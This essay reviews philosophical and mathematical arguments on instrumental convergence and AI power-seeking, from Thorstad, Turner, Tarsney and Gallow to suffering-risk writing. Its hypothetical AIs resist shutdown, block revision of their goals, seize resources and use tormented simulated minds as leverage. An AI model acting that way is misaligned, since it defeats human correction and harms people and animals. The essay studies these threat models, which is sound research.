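Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom's thesis runs together claims that need separate arguments. He distinguishes three:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would increase the chance of an agent achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
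- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose its power permanently and catastrophically.

Defenders of the thesis mostly argue for Goal Realization. Thorstad quotes several recent definitions that are limited to the claim that certain instrumental goals are useful for many final goals. The fear that AI will take over the world depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, a much stronger claim.

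Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he knew he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might bend these principles now and then, but he wouldn't abandon them for a large gain. So Goal Realization is true of Thorstad and money, but we can't infer from it how far he will go to get money. The step from Goal Pursuit to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is even larger. Most people want a salary, but few would rob a bank. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because they fear failure but also because most people find the idea unappealing.

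*No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, a post by a researcher who wrote a PhD on the question, argues that nobody can predict a bad outcome without some view of how the AI chooses among plans. It responds to some people's view that instrumental convergence is a fact about which plans work and would hold whatever the AI's psychology. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are less doubtful, and count instrumental convergence among the reasons to expect that AI systems will seek power and self-preservation.

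Thorstad's bank example is much less reassuring about the copier than about Thorstad, though he does not draw this conclusion himself. He leaves the bank alone because of values that the thought experiment removes. If he cared nothing for the customers, for fairness or for the law, and was sure to escape, it is hard to see what would stop him. The copier is in that position, and it always has a use for more. So for the copier, the step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit looks fairly sound, and if the copier were strong enough, the step to catastrophe would look sound too. The cockroach mind also lacks these scruples, but if it already had what it wanted, it might not want to rule the world. Thorstad's distinction between pursuing power and pursuing it to a catastrophic degree therefore still matters for the cockroach mind.

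Thorstad also addresses whether anyone would build a mind with so few values. He accepts that AI systems will often be slightly misaligned, for example by caring a little too much about people drinking green tea. But he argues that a catastrophe requires a far more misaligned system, such as one that gives much too little weight to human disempowerment or values another goal so highly that it outweighs everything people stand to lose.

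People who expect such systems point to examples of training going wrong. In one, designers rewarded an agent for seeing few dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake, and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, that gives everyone tumours to get more patients for its trials.

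Thorstad replies that the real examples involve very simple systems, and that systems trained on most of human knowledge are much less likely to misunderstand us so badly. He put Russell's case to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, and it refused to infect anyone, saying its aim would be to save lives and end suffering. He is right that the mistake over keys and chests is little evidence of how a system able to explain that mistake would behave. But an answer in a chat is also weak evidence of what a system would do if it had the power to act. It mainly shows that the model understands why the plan is wrong, which a copier could understand too. Thorstad also disputes theorems meant to show that most goals favour seeking power.

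### Why chess programs stayed harmless

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Boudry raises a problem for the argument that began with a chess robot. Developers have been selecting chess programs for greater ability for decades, and the programs now play far better than any grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control. Boudry adds in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, published by Human Progress, that no chess program resists when someone switches it off just before it delivers checkmate.

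The usual reply is that, as Müller and Cannon noted, a chess program has no information about anything beyond the board, so it can't consider guarding its power cable. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) uses this fact against Omohundro. It argues that a program's goal has meaning only within its search space, the set of options its designers let it consider, so more computing power could never lead the program to look for a way to win outside the game.

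This explains well why chess programs have stayed harmless, but it is much less reassuring about an AI agent that can send emails, rent servers and run code, because that agent's search space includes much of the real world. Omohundro also had in mind a robot that, unlike an ordinary chess program, could foresee the effects of its actions, including changes to its own software and hardware. The history of chess programs shows that great skill alone doesn't produce a wish to survive, but we can't infer from it what a skilled planner would do if its goal concerned the world outside the game.

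In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry also argues that people use the word "goal" for two different things: the lasting drives that animals carry from one situation to the next, and the narrow targets that programs have only in a particular context. He thinks designers should keep an AI's goals narrow by telling it to pursue its task only while it is running and always subject to new instructions. An AI with that goal would lose nothing, by its own standard, if someone switched it off.

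Omohundro is pessimistic about adding restrictions. He expects that a system designed to feel revulsion at changing its own code would build another agent to make the changes. But that system still wants the result that the restriction blocks, whereas a system whose goal really lapsed at shutdown would want nothing that shutdown prevents. Boudry's proposal might therefore succeed if designers could reliably instil such a goal.

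It wouldn't help with the copier, whose goal is by definition to make copies that last. Boudry accepts that such a goal is possible. He shares Heylighen's worry about natural selection among AI systems that copy themselves, and he supports a ban on releasing such systems. He disagrees with Omohundro and Bostrom about where such a goal would come from.

### How strong the agent has to be

An agent that wants resources might buy them, and it will take them by force only if that serves its goal better, which depends on how strong it is compared with everyone else. Bostrom's prediction of unlimited expansion applies mainly to a superintelligence with no serious rivals or opposition. He accepts that expansion may take too many resources to be worthwhile for an agent without efficient technology, and that the presence of other superintelligences could change the argument in ways nobody fully understood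 when he wrote.

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2026) suggests that even a much stronger agent might not take everything. Thompson models a superintelligence that does not care about human welfare and wants to make paperclips, for which it needs zinc that people own. If people can punish theft and are better off punishing it than tolerating it, the superintelligence buys the zinc. If they can't punish theft but can move to a rival superintelligence's territory, it may take only some of the zinc to keep them from leaving.

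In a grimmer version, people can neither punish the superintelligence nor escape. It can seize everything now and gain *S*, but people then lose their reason to produce much, so it can seize only a smaller amount *s* in each later year. Or it can take a tax *T* every year and leave people enough to keep working. If it values a gain next year at δ times the same gain now, taxing is at least as good as seizing when

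δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With invented values of 100 for *S*, 10 for *s* and 40 for *T*, the superintelligence would tax people as long as δ was at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because software has no natural lifespan. Even one with only one chance to steal might pay people in advance if they refused to produce a surplus that it could take. In his model, the worst outcome requires that the superintelligence is short-sighted and that people can't punish it or escape.

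The last condition makes the cockroach mind harder to assess. If it cared mostly about the present, it would have little reason to protect itself against distant threats. But if it was strong and wanted something people had, it would also have little reason to leave them anything for later.

Thompson's model assumes that the superintelligence gains more from people's work than it would from replacing them. But if the copier could clear a town and fill it with machinery worth 50 a year to it, it would gain more than it does from a tax of 40, and patience would only strengthen its reason to do so. Thompson argues that people would remain useful even if the superintelligence could do every job better, because its computing power might be more valuable elsewhere. This is plausible while computing power is scarce, but less so if the copier can build more computers using the land and energy that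 keep people alive.

The people it kept alive might not live well, either. Thompson says the same logic applies to slavery, with the superintelligence as a rational slave-owner. Most animals would have even less protection under the model. A wild bird owns no zinc and can't threaten to stop producing it, so a superintelligence that wanted the bird's marsh would lose nothing by draining it.

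## What the mathematical models prove

The case for expecting harm from an indifferent superintelligence has so far relied on examples, such as a copier that drains a marsh to make room for machinery. Several researchers have tried to prove parts of this case. A proof guarantees its conclusion only under its model's assumptions, so its relevance here depends on whether a mind with the values of a virus or a cockroach would satisfy them.

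### Goals that leave something out

Stuart Russell observed that a system that optimises some variables will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a delivery firm tells a program only to make journeys as quick as possible. The program will increase noise, fuel use and tyre wear by any amount to save a second.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a set of attributes that people value, such as clean air or free time. Each attribute has a minimum, and they all share a limited budget, so beyond some point raising one means lowering another. A robot is given a goal that mentions only some of the attributes, and it always prefers more of those. The paper's first theorem proves that if the robot's changes to the world settle down, every attribute missing from the goal ends at its minimum.

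Suppose the robot has finished optimizing and an attribute missing from its goal is still above the minimum. The robot could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed part of the budget to increase something its goal does mention. It would prefer the result, so it can't have finished optimizing.

The paper illustrates the model with a website that ranks posts. People value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose, to use invented figures, that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. The robot's goal includes only revenue and engagement. If the robot shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to those two, the total rises to 20 when all four stand at 5, and anyone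 who inspected the work at that point would be pleased with it. But the total then falls to about 14, with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being at zero.

This delay may be one reason real cases look mild. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that agents which exploit flaws in their goals have typically behaved in unintended but benign ways. Most of those agents were also weak, or confined to games, so their behavior is limited evidence of how stronger agents would act.

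A second theorem shows that the robot will eventually push people's utility to or below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. Some neglected attribute must be able to fall far enough, and changing the world too much in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for example, if each further unit of anything matters less and less to people but still uses up the budget. The number of birds in a marsh can't fall below zero, so the first theorem is more relevant to wildlife.

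The copier doesn't quite fit the model, because people don't value copies of a computer program. But the proof of the first theorem still works if the copies need the same land and energy as everything else. The result depends on this shared budget, because it lets the robot take supplies from whatever its goal omits. The theorem also assumes that more is always better for the robot. A cockroach's drive for food stops when the animal is full, so the theorem doesn't cover a cockroach-like mind whose drives are satisfied.

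Designers have good reasons for leaving things out of a goal. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares specifying a goal to writing a contract. Writing a contract that covers every eventuality is usually impossible or too expensive, so people often sign an incomplete one and expect to renegotiate when they know more.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can reliably improve matters by revising the robot's goal at regular intervals, each time naming the attributes that matter most to them at that point. This works for as long as some attributes matter more than others, if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The robot must also let people revise its goal, and a copier would try to prevent any revision that it expected to result in fewer copies. Another remedy is a robot that leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged,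 but such a robot is hard to build because it must protect many things nobody has written down.

### Resources in a place the agent ignores

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015) try to formalize Omohundro's argument about useful subgoals. Their model divides the world into regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions, and fixed rules determine how each region changes and what new resources the agent gets. In this model, the agent will take resources even from regions that don't matter to it, unless its goal rules this out or taking them would use too many resources.

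The reason is easiest to see if the agent's total value is a sum over regions:

*V* = *V*<sub>1</sub> + *V*<sub>2</sub> + … + *V*<sub>n</sub>

If the agent is indifferent to the marsh, the marsh's term in this sum stays the same whatever happens there. But materials from the marsh can raise the other terms. Suppose the marsh holds 10 units of useful material and draining it uses up 3 units. The agent gains a net 7 units to use elsewhere and loses nothing it values, so it drains the marsh.

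The agent would leave the marsh alone if draining it used more than 10 units, perhaps because people would defend it, or if its goal gave the birds more weight than the 7 units. An agent that is indifferent to a place would therefore damage it for even a small net gain.

The result depends on the agent being able to carry resources from one region to another and use them there. The copier always has a use for 7 more units. A cockroach mind that already has enough food and shelter may have no use for them, and then it would have no reason either to drain the marsh or to spare it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects more generally that Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume particular rules for how regions evolve and how resources produce more resources, so their proof gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

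### Would slight concern be enough?

Some people hope that a superintelligence would care about living things at least a little, and that this would be enough because it could spare some of its vast resources for them. Whether a little care would be enough depends on how quickly the superintelligence's interest in each thing it values declines as it gets more of it.

Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources to divide between copies of itself and living things. It gives *x* units to copies and *y* units to living things, and it assigns copies a weight of 1 and living things a weight of *w*.

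If value is linear in both, the total is *x* + *wy*. Moving one unit from living things to copies gains 1 and loses *w*. If *w* is below 1, even at 0.99, every such move raises the total, so the agent leaves nothing for living things.

If value is logarithmic in both, the total is ln *x* + *w* ln *y*, and each further unit adds less than the one before. The agent does best when one more unit would add the same value on either side:

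1/*x* = *w*/*y*, so *y* = 100*w*/(1 + *w*)

With a weight of 0.01, this leaves living things about 1 unit. A logarithm falls without limit as *y* approaches zero, so the agent takes everything only if *w* is exactly zero.

Other assumptions give other answers:

| Value of copies | Value of living things | Units left if *w* = 0.01 | Units left if *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 0 | 0 |
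| Linear | Logarithmic | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Square root | Square root | 0.01 | 20 |
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | 1 | 33 |

The optimistic case is strongest when both values are logarithmic. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. If an agent with such values controlled all the Sun's light and gave living things a weight of one billionth, it would leave them about twice as much light as the Earth gets now.

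But a virus's goal is linear rather than logarithmic, because the copier values every copy equally. If we gave it a logarithmic concern for living things with a weight of 0.01, it would leave them 0.01 units, even if it had a million units to divide. Beyond that amount, using more for copies is worth more to it than leaving more for living things, however large the total.

In the linear case with a weight of 0.5, the agent's concern for living things is more than slight, but copies still outweigh it. Thorstad calls this "rapid swamping". Knowing how much an AI cares about us is therefore not enough to tell whether it would harm us.

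A small share of resources may also help much less than its size suggests. If a population of animals needs 5 units to survive, 1 unit is no better than none. The agent might instead use its unit on living things that need few resources, such as a tank of bacteria, if that was all its concern required. It would also start on Earth, where the nearest resources are the ones that people and animals already use, so it might take those before it had any of the rest of the Sun's light to share.

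### Most goals favour staying switched on

The best-known theorems about power don't assume a particular goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what would be best for most goals an agent might have. In their model, the agent's actions move it through a finite set of states, and its reward depends on the state it is in. A discount rate, γ, sets how much the agent values later rewards relative to earlier ones, and an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. The agent always follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible, given this discounting.

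For example, a patient agent might have to choose between switching itself off for good and staying on to settle in one of two rooms. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to these three endings. Switching off is best in the two cases where it gets the reward of 3, and staying on is best in the other four. With 999 rooms, staying on would be best in 999 cases out of 1,000.

To define "most", Turner and colleagues take any reward function, consider every way of swapping its rewards among the states, and count how many of the resulting versions favour each action. They proved that at least as many versions favour one action as another if the first leads to a set of options that contains a copy, under different labels, of everything the second offers. They assume that each action is the agent's only way to reach its set of options.

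They define power as how well the agent could do from a state, on average, over a range of reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the most discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because the agent has no control over it. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number, and having a choice of two rooms has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two.

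Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze, gives a larger example. If the player walks into a ghost, the game stops for good on one final screen. If the player avoids it, thousands of other endings remain possible. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

Seeking power is sometimes a detour, so this result isn't true by definition. In one example, the first route leads to three possible endings, and the second leads more directly to two of them. The first route gives more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But with random rewards, the agent needs the first route only when the third ending is best, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise it takes the direct route.

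These theorems apply best to the indifference reading of the thought experiment, in which the superintelligence might want almost anything. They add little for the copier, because we already know its goal and can see without counting reward functions that switching it off would reduce the number of copies it makes.

The theorems also don't prove that agents would harm others. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also say their results don't prove that a superintelligence would seek power.

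### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that these theorems can't support the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. He distinguishes the claim that power is useful from the claim that agents would pursue it to a catastrophic degree, and he thinks the theorems mostly concern something else. Showing that an AI would resist being switched off doesn't show that it would try to take over the world, though the resistance would matter if it did try. The kind of power in the theorems is also compatible with harmless aims, since an agent might put itself in the best possible position to save whales.

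In his next objection, he supposes that designers replace the single switched-off state with Dreamland, a set of 1,000 connected states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave Dreamland. If there are only two rooms outside, entering Dreamland is best in 1,000 of every 1,002 cases. By the same reasoning that made agents look likely to resist shutdown, they now look likely to choose this substitute for it.

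This conclusion implies that there is an easy way to make AI safe. Thorstad suspects that a sophisticated agent would instead notice that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, and would value them about equally. If so, the number of states is little help in predicting what an agent will do, and the original argument loses its force too.

This seems right as a criticism of counting, but it wouldn't reassure anyone about the copier. The copier would stay out of Dreamland because it can't make many copies there. It resists shutdown because of what it wants, regardless of the number of states.

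Thorstad's last objection is that we learn nothing about an actual agent by swapping its rewards around. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if the numbers were swapped, but it doesn't follow that he was lucky to turn out as he did. If we added blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of assigning the numbers would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. His upbringing and capacity to learn made some values far more likely than others, and he expects training to do something similar for AI.

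Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that some of the swapped versions may be more likely in practice than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. So the two sides disagree mainly about how well training works, which the theorems don't address.

### Agents with random desires

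Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks how much we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its desires. He supposes that the agent's desires are chosen at random and works out which choices rationality would favour. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open. But Gallow doesn't think this amounts to a general tendency to seek power, and he suggests that disempowering humans might even reduce the agent's options, because it would have fewer other agents to deal with.

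In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow explained that if an agent has random desires and sticks to its plans, then for any two complete plans, it is equally likely to prefer either one. This is true even if one plan starts with acquiring a factory and the other with a nap.

But there may be far more plans that start with acquiring the factory, because a factory makes many other things possible. If 900 of 1,000 plans started that way, and each plan had the same chance of being the best, the agent would start by acquiring the factory nine times out of ten. Gallow accepts that the number of such plans creates a bias towards power, but he thinks there is also a bias against it, because plans that involve acquiring power tend to leave more to chance. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the example under discussion.

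Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and whose goals are random, in the sense that no outcome is more likely than any other to be the one it values most. He treats power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that the agent can bring about. Two of his results are quite strong:

- If one option lets the agent do everything that another does and something else besides, the agent is more likely to choose the first.
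- If one option extends what the agent can do in every direction, as a large sum of money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some cost or risk to get it.

The first result applies to survival if we idealise slightly. An agent that survives can always do nothing, which has roughly the same effect as being dead, but it can also do many other things.

Most real choices, however, involve giving something up. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each.

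An agent that likes every outcome except one should take the first option, because it is then certain to avoid the bad outcome. With the second option, it has a 1 in 12 chance of ending up with that outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome should take the second option, which raises its chance of success from 1 in 9 to 1 in 4. We can't tell which option offers more useful power without knowing something about what the agent wants.

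The contrast between agents that are easy to please and those that are hard to please fits the two minds in the thought experiment fairly well. Most futures suit the cockroach mind if it is fed, sheltered and safe, so it mainly wants the power to prevent a few bad ones. For the virus-like copier, any future in which something else uses the land or energy falls short of the best one.

Tarsney is less doubtful about prediction when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. For almost any goal, such power would be at least as good as nearly any alternative. The exceptions are agents that already expect a very good outcome without it, or that would have to give up a great deal to get it. If many powers compete and none can get close to absolute control, knowing that something is useful for many goals may help much less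 in predicting what an agent will do.

His argument predicts most when a superintelligence has no serious rivals. In that case, the copier would want near-absolute power, and the cockroach mind might fall under the exception.

Even so, one agent can have power without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by asking, so each has absolute power over the order. He thinks power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves the proof to others. People who want to keep their farmland would be in such a contest with a copier trying to cover it with machinery.

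### What kind of agent the proofs describe

All these proofs concern agents that choose well by a fixed standard, and most assume that the agent chooses perfectly. Trained AI systems rarely find the best possible policy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that an option is of little use to an agent that can't find it. For example, some lottery ticket would make you rich, but you don't have the power to win the lottery, because you can't tell which ticket to choose. They expect their main conclusions to extend to imperfect agents, but this hasn't been proved.

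A superintelligence would presumably come closer to perfect choices than present systems do, but it is less clear that it would have consistent preferences. One argument is that an agent without them would accept trades that are certain to leave it worse off, so training or competition would eliminate such agents. Tarsney assumes consistent preferences for his own proofs but is sceptical of that argument. An agent might also dislike the act of seizing power, whatever it stood to gain. Tarsney's main results leave such feelings out, although he thinks that an agent we know nothing about is no more likely to dislike seizing power than to like it.

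The proofs also don't show which goals trained systems are likely to have. Turner and colleagues count every rearrangement of rewards equally, and Gallow and Tarsney draw goals at random to represent ignorance, but developers don't choose goals at random. Training might make a desire for power much rarer than it is among random goals, as Thorstad expects, or more common, for example by rewarding systems for finishing long tasks despite obstacles. Only evidence about actual systems, including experiments on whether they act as consistent optimisers, can show which is closer to the truth.

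Tarsney points out that the exact probability may not matter much for deciding whether to worry, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power over people would be reason enough. But that figure is his illustration, and none of the theorems gives a probability for a real trained system.

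## What would count as harm to sentient life

Even if we could prove that an indifferent agent would drain a marsh, we would still need to work out how bad that would be, and for whom. Harm here means harm to any sentient being, not only humans, and it includes more than death. A superintelligence could also prevent good lives that would have come later, create new minds that suffer, or take control away from people while leaving them alive. Four invented outcomes show how one of these harms can occur without the others.

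| Outcome | Human deaths | Animal deaths | Future good lives lost | New suffering | Human loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copier covers the Earth with unfeeling machinery | All | All | All | None | Total |
| The copier does the same with workers that feel pain | All | All | All | Possibly vast | Total |
| The cockroach mind rules people but lets them live | Few | Few | Unclear | Unclear | Nearly total |
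| The cockroach mind buries its backups and keeps to itself | None | None | None | None | None |

Someone who counts only human deaths would see no difference between the first two outcomes and would find the third fairly mild. Counting animals makes the numbers much larger, but it also makes the outcomes harder to judge. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites a United Nations estimate that people slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food in 2012. A copier that took over the world's farmland would kill the animals on it, but it would also end factory farming.

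Bostrom once estimated that a single star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds, so future lives could vastly outnumber everyone alive today. If preventing a good life is as bad as ending one, nearly all the harm in the first outcome comes from preventing future lives. Many people reject this. They would rather help a million people in pain than create ten million happy new ones. On their view, the copier still does a terrible thing by killing people, but leaving the galaxy empty wrongs nobody. Philosophers have found it hard to turn this intuition into a consistent theory.

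People could also lose control without dying. Sotala and Gloor use "value extinction" for a future in which some form of humanity survives, but an AI runs everything by values that everyone alive today would consider worthless. This could happen gradually. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik (2014) imagines machines that begin as trading partners, put humans out of business and slowly gain political power. He compares this to the United States, which gained outsized influence after the Second World War without killing everyone else. A comfortable life under such machines might involve little harm if only pleasure and pain count, but if people have a right to autonomy, losing it would itself be a harm.

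### Outcomes worse than extinction

Sotala and Gloor argue by analogy with individual lives that human extinction isn't the worst possible outcome. In a survey they cite, most of the severely ill hospital patients who responded considered some conditions, such as depending on a feeding tube, worse than death. A civilisation can presumably also have a fate worse than extinction.

They define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. They distinguish outcomes by how the suffering compares with everything else:

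- In an **astronomical suffering outcome**, only a fraction of the population suffers terribly, but the population is so large that this fraction outweighs all of Earth's past suffering.
- In a **net suffering outcome**, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones at some point in time.
- In a **pan-generational net suffering outcome**, they do so across everyone who will ever live.

Suppose that 10<sup>20</sup> minds exist, and that one in a million is in torment while the rest are happy. Then 10<sup>14</sup> minds would be in torment, roughly a thousand times the number of humans ever born. A classical utilitarian, who weighs total happiness against total suffering, might accept this because the happiness outweighs the suffering. Someone who believes that no amount of happiness can make up for torture would not accept it, and might prefer an empty universe.

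The argument about severity is persuasive, since it needs only the premise that some lives are worse than no life. Sotala and Gloor also claim that s-risks are about as probable as extinction, but their support for this is weaker, because they describe several ways such outcomes could arise without estimating how likely any of them is. They acknowledge an obvious reason for optimism, that hardly anyone wants the future to go badly for its own sake, but reply that competition and convenience can produce misery nobody wanted, as factory farming does.

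### Suffering minds as tools

An indifferent superintelligence wouldn't create suffering for its own sake, but it might find suffering minds useful. Pain guides animals' behaviour, and the fact that it is widespread among them suggests that it may be a simple way to guide behaviour. A superintelligence building robots or software workers might give them something like pain for the same reason. Sympathy wouldn't stop it, and it would have no need to treat the workers well if they couldn't refuse to work. Sotala and Gloor call such workers "suffering subroutines".

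These workers might not have pleasures to compensate. According to one psychological theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as escape from danger, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. A superintelligence that wanted obedient workers might find fear much more useful than joy.

A superintelligence could also run simulations detailed enough to be conscious. Simulated people would help it predict real people, and a simulated history of life might help it estimate how common aliens are. It could then delete the simulated minds, which Bostrom calls mind crime. An indifferent superintelligence might even threaten to torture simulated minds, or actually torture them, to make an opponent who cared about them give in.

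All this depends on what it takes to suffer. A superintelligence might create huge numbers of suffering minds without noticing if very simple processes can suffer, but few or none if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model. Tomasik adds that a finished paperclip factory might need hardly any intelligent workers, because simple machines could repeat the same steps forever. The philosopher Susan Schneider suggests that a superintelligence might do away with consciousness, much as an experienced driver no longer has to think about driving on a familiar road.

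The copier is harder to assess than the paperclip maximiser because it makes minds, or at least descriptions of minds, and its copies might be able to suffer, which paperclips can't. It might fill the galaxy with memory chips if a stored file counts as a copy, or with active minds if a copy has to be running. Whether those active minds felt anything, and what they felt, could matter more than everything else the copier did. It would have no reason to make happy copies unless they lasted longer. The cockroach mind would need far fewer workers, though it might still simulate its enemies to stay safe.

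### When the values are almost right

In an essay on near misses for his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik disputes that an AI with nearly human values would be safer than one with a virus's values. An AI that has learned most of what we value might create vast numbers of creatures like us and get something important wrong, while an AI built only to make paperclips would have no particular reason to create them.

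In his most extreme example, which he calls SignFlip, an AI has a perfect description of human values, but an error puts a minus sign in front of it. The AI then works to make the universe as bad as possible by human standards. He compares this to a mistake in 2016, when an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to warn a colleague that an email was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". The typo helped hackers get into the campaign chairman's account, while a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

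In his milder example, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly off, so it creates creatures with severe depression or anxiety. Sotala and Gloor describe a related danger, that an AI might faithfully adopt a bad human value. For example, some Victorians opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because they thought the drugs might cause improper dreams.

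Tomasik expects the risk of a near miss to rise and then fall as people do more work on alignment, because the AI's goals would be nowhere near ours with no such work and exactly right with perfect work. Nobody knows where the risk peaks or how large it becomes.

Tomasik says he has no firm opinion on whether an almost aligned AI would cause more suffering overall than an indifferent one. An AI that made the MisconfiguredMinds mistake might still know enough about human values to avoid the worst agonies, whereas a paperclip maximiser would run agonising experiments whenever they were useful. SignFlip would be far worse than either, but it looks easier to prevent, because computers can correct stray errors in memory and separate teams could check the goal.

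Tomasik's 2014 essay gives made-up scores for the suffering that might follow from a typical rogue AI and from a "human-inspired" one, before accounting for near misses. The scores total about −210 for the rogue AI and −228 for the human-inspired AI. But −100 of the second total is a guess about simulations that people might value for their own sake, such as games with conscious monsters to kill. If we halve that guess, the total becomes −178, and the human-inspired AI looks better. The scores leave out happiness, and Tomasik warns that they have huge error bars. They are best read as a list of things to worry about.

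Even an AI perfectly aligned with people's current values might not protect animals. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that such alignment could preserve society's moral failings and even make them permanent. For instance, an AI that gave people everything they want might build more factory farms. The optimistic reply is that people keep such farms for cheap meat, not to make animals suffer, so better technology could make the cruelty unnecessary.

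If the near-miss argument is right, the virus and the cockroach are not the most dangerous models for a superintelligence's values, though neither is safe. Foundational Research Institute's *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) argues that avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier than achieving a very specific good one. One proposal is to give an AI a simple fallback goal in case its main goal fails a safety check.

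### Would an empty world be better for animals?

A copier that drained a marsh would kill the frogs in it, but it would also end the hunger, disease and predation there. Some people who care about wild animals think this would count in its favour. Brian Tomasik argues for this view in *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering*, published on Reducing Suffering. He even thinks that ants benefit on the whole when somebody builds an art gallery on their field, because their lives contain so much suffering.

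His argument starts from how animals reproduce. Many species have hundreds of young, and most of them starve or get eaten before they have had time to enjoy anything. Most wild animals are small and belong to such species. So even if a lion's life is worth living, total welfare across all animals could be heavily negative.

*The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering* replies that this focuses on the most gruesome moments. Its example is a zebra that lives for 25 years and takes six minutes to die in a lion's jaws. If the zebra is awake for 16 hours a day, it has about 8.8 million waking minutes, so each of those six minutes would have to be about 1.5 million times as bad as an average waking minute was good to outweigh an otherwise pleasant life. The essay gives 2.19 million because it also counts the hours asleep. It adds that the lions enjoy the meal.

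A painful death is more likely to outweigh the good in a short life. If a newly hatched fish lives for ten hours and spends the last one dying, that hour needs to be only nine times as bad as each earlier hour was good to cancel them all out. The essay concedes that animals that die young are less likely to have happy lives. Its main objection is that nobody can check these comparisons. Two people who disagree about which of two jugs holds more water can fill them and find out, but they can't compare a fly's pain with a lion's pleasure that way.

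Other evidence about whether wild animals have good lives is just as hard to interpret. Faunalytics' *Wild Animals Can Live Positive Lives* argues that constant fear would be a poor adaptation, and that animals take pleasure in play, courtship and foraging. *Most animals have bad lives* argues that animals' desire to stay alive doesn't show that their lives are good, because a creature could want to go on living however much it suffered. In the discussion of *Why Research into Wild Animal Suffering Concerns me*, someone who had worked in the field wrote that learning about particular species had made them much less confident that fast-breeding animals mostly have bad lives.

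Even if most wild lives were bad, it wouldn't follow that killing the animals was right. An animal that exists may have a claim not to be killed, which a merely possible animal doesn't have. *Infant mortality and the argument from life history* imagines an intelligent species that has a thousand young at a time, and all but one are eaten alive by their siblings. Its author is torn about whether such a species should die out, partly because diversity may be valuable in itself.

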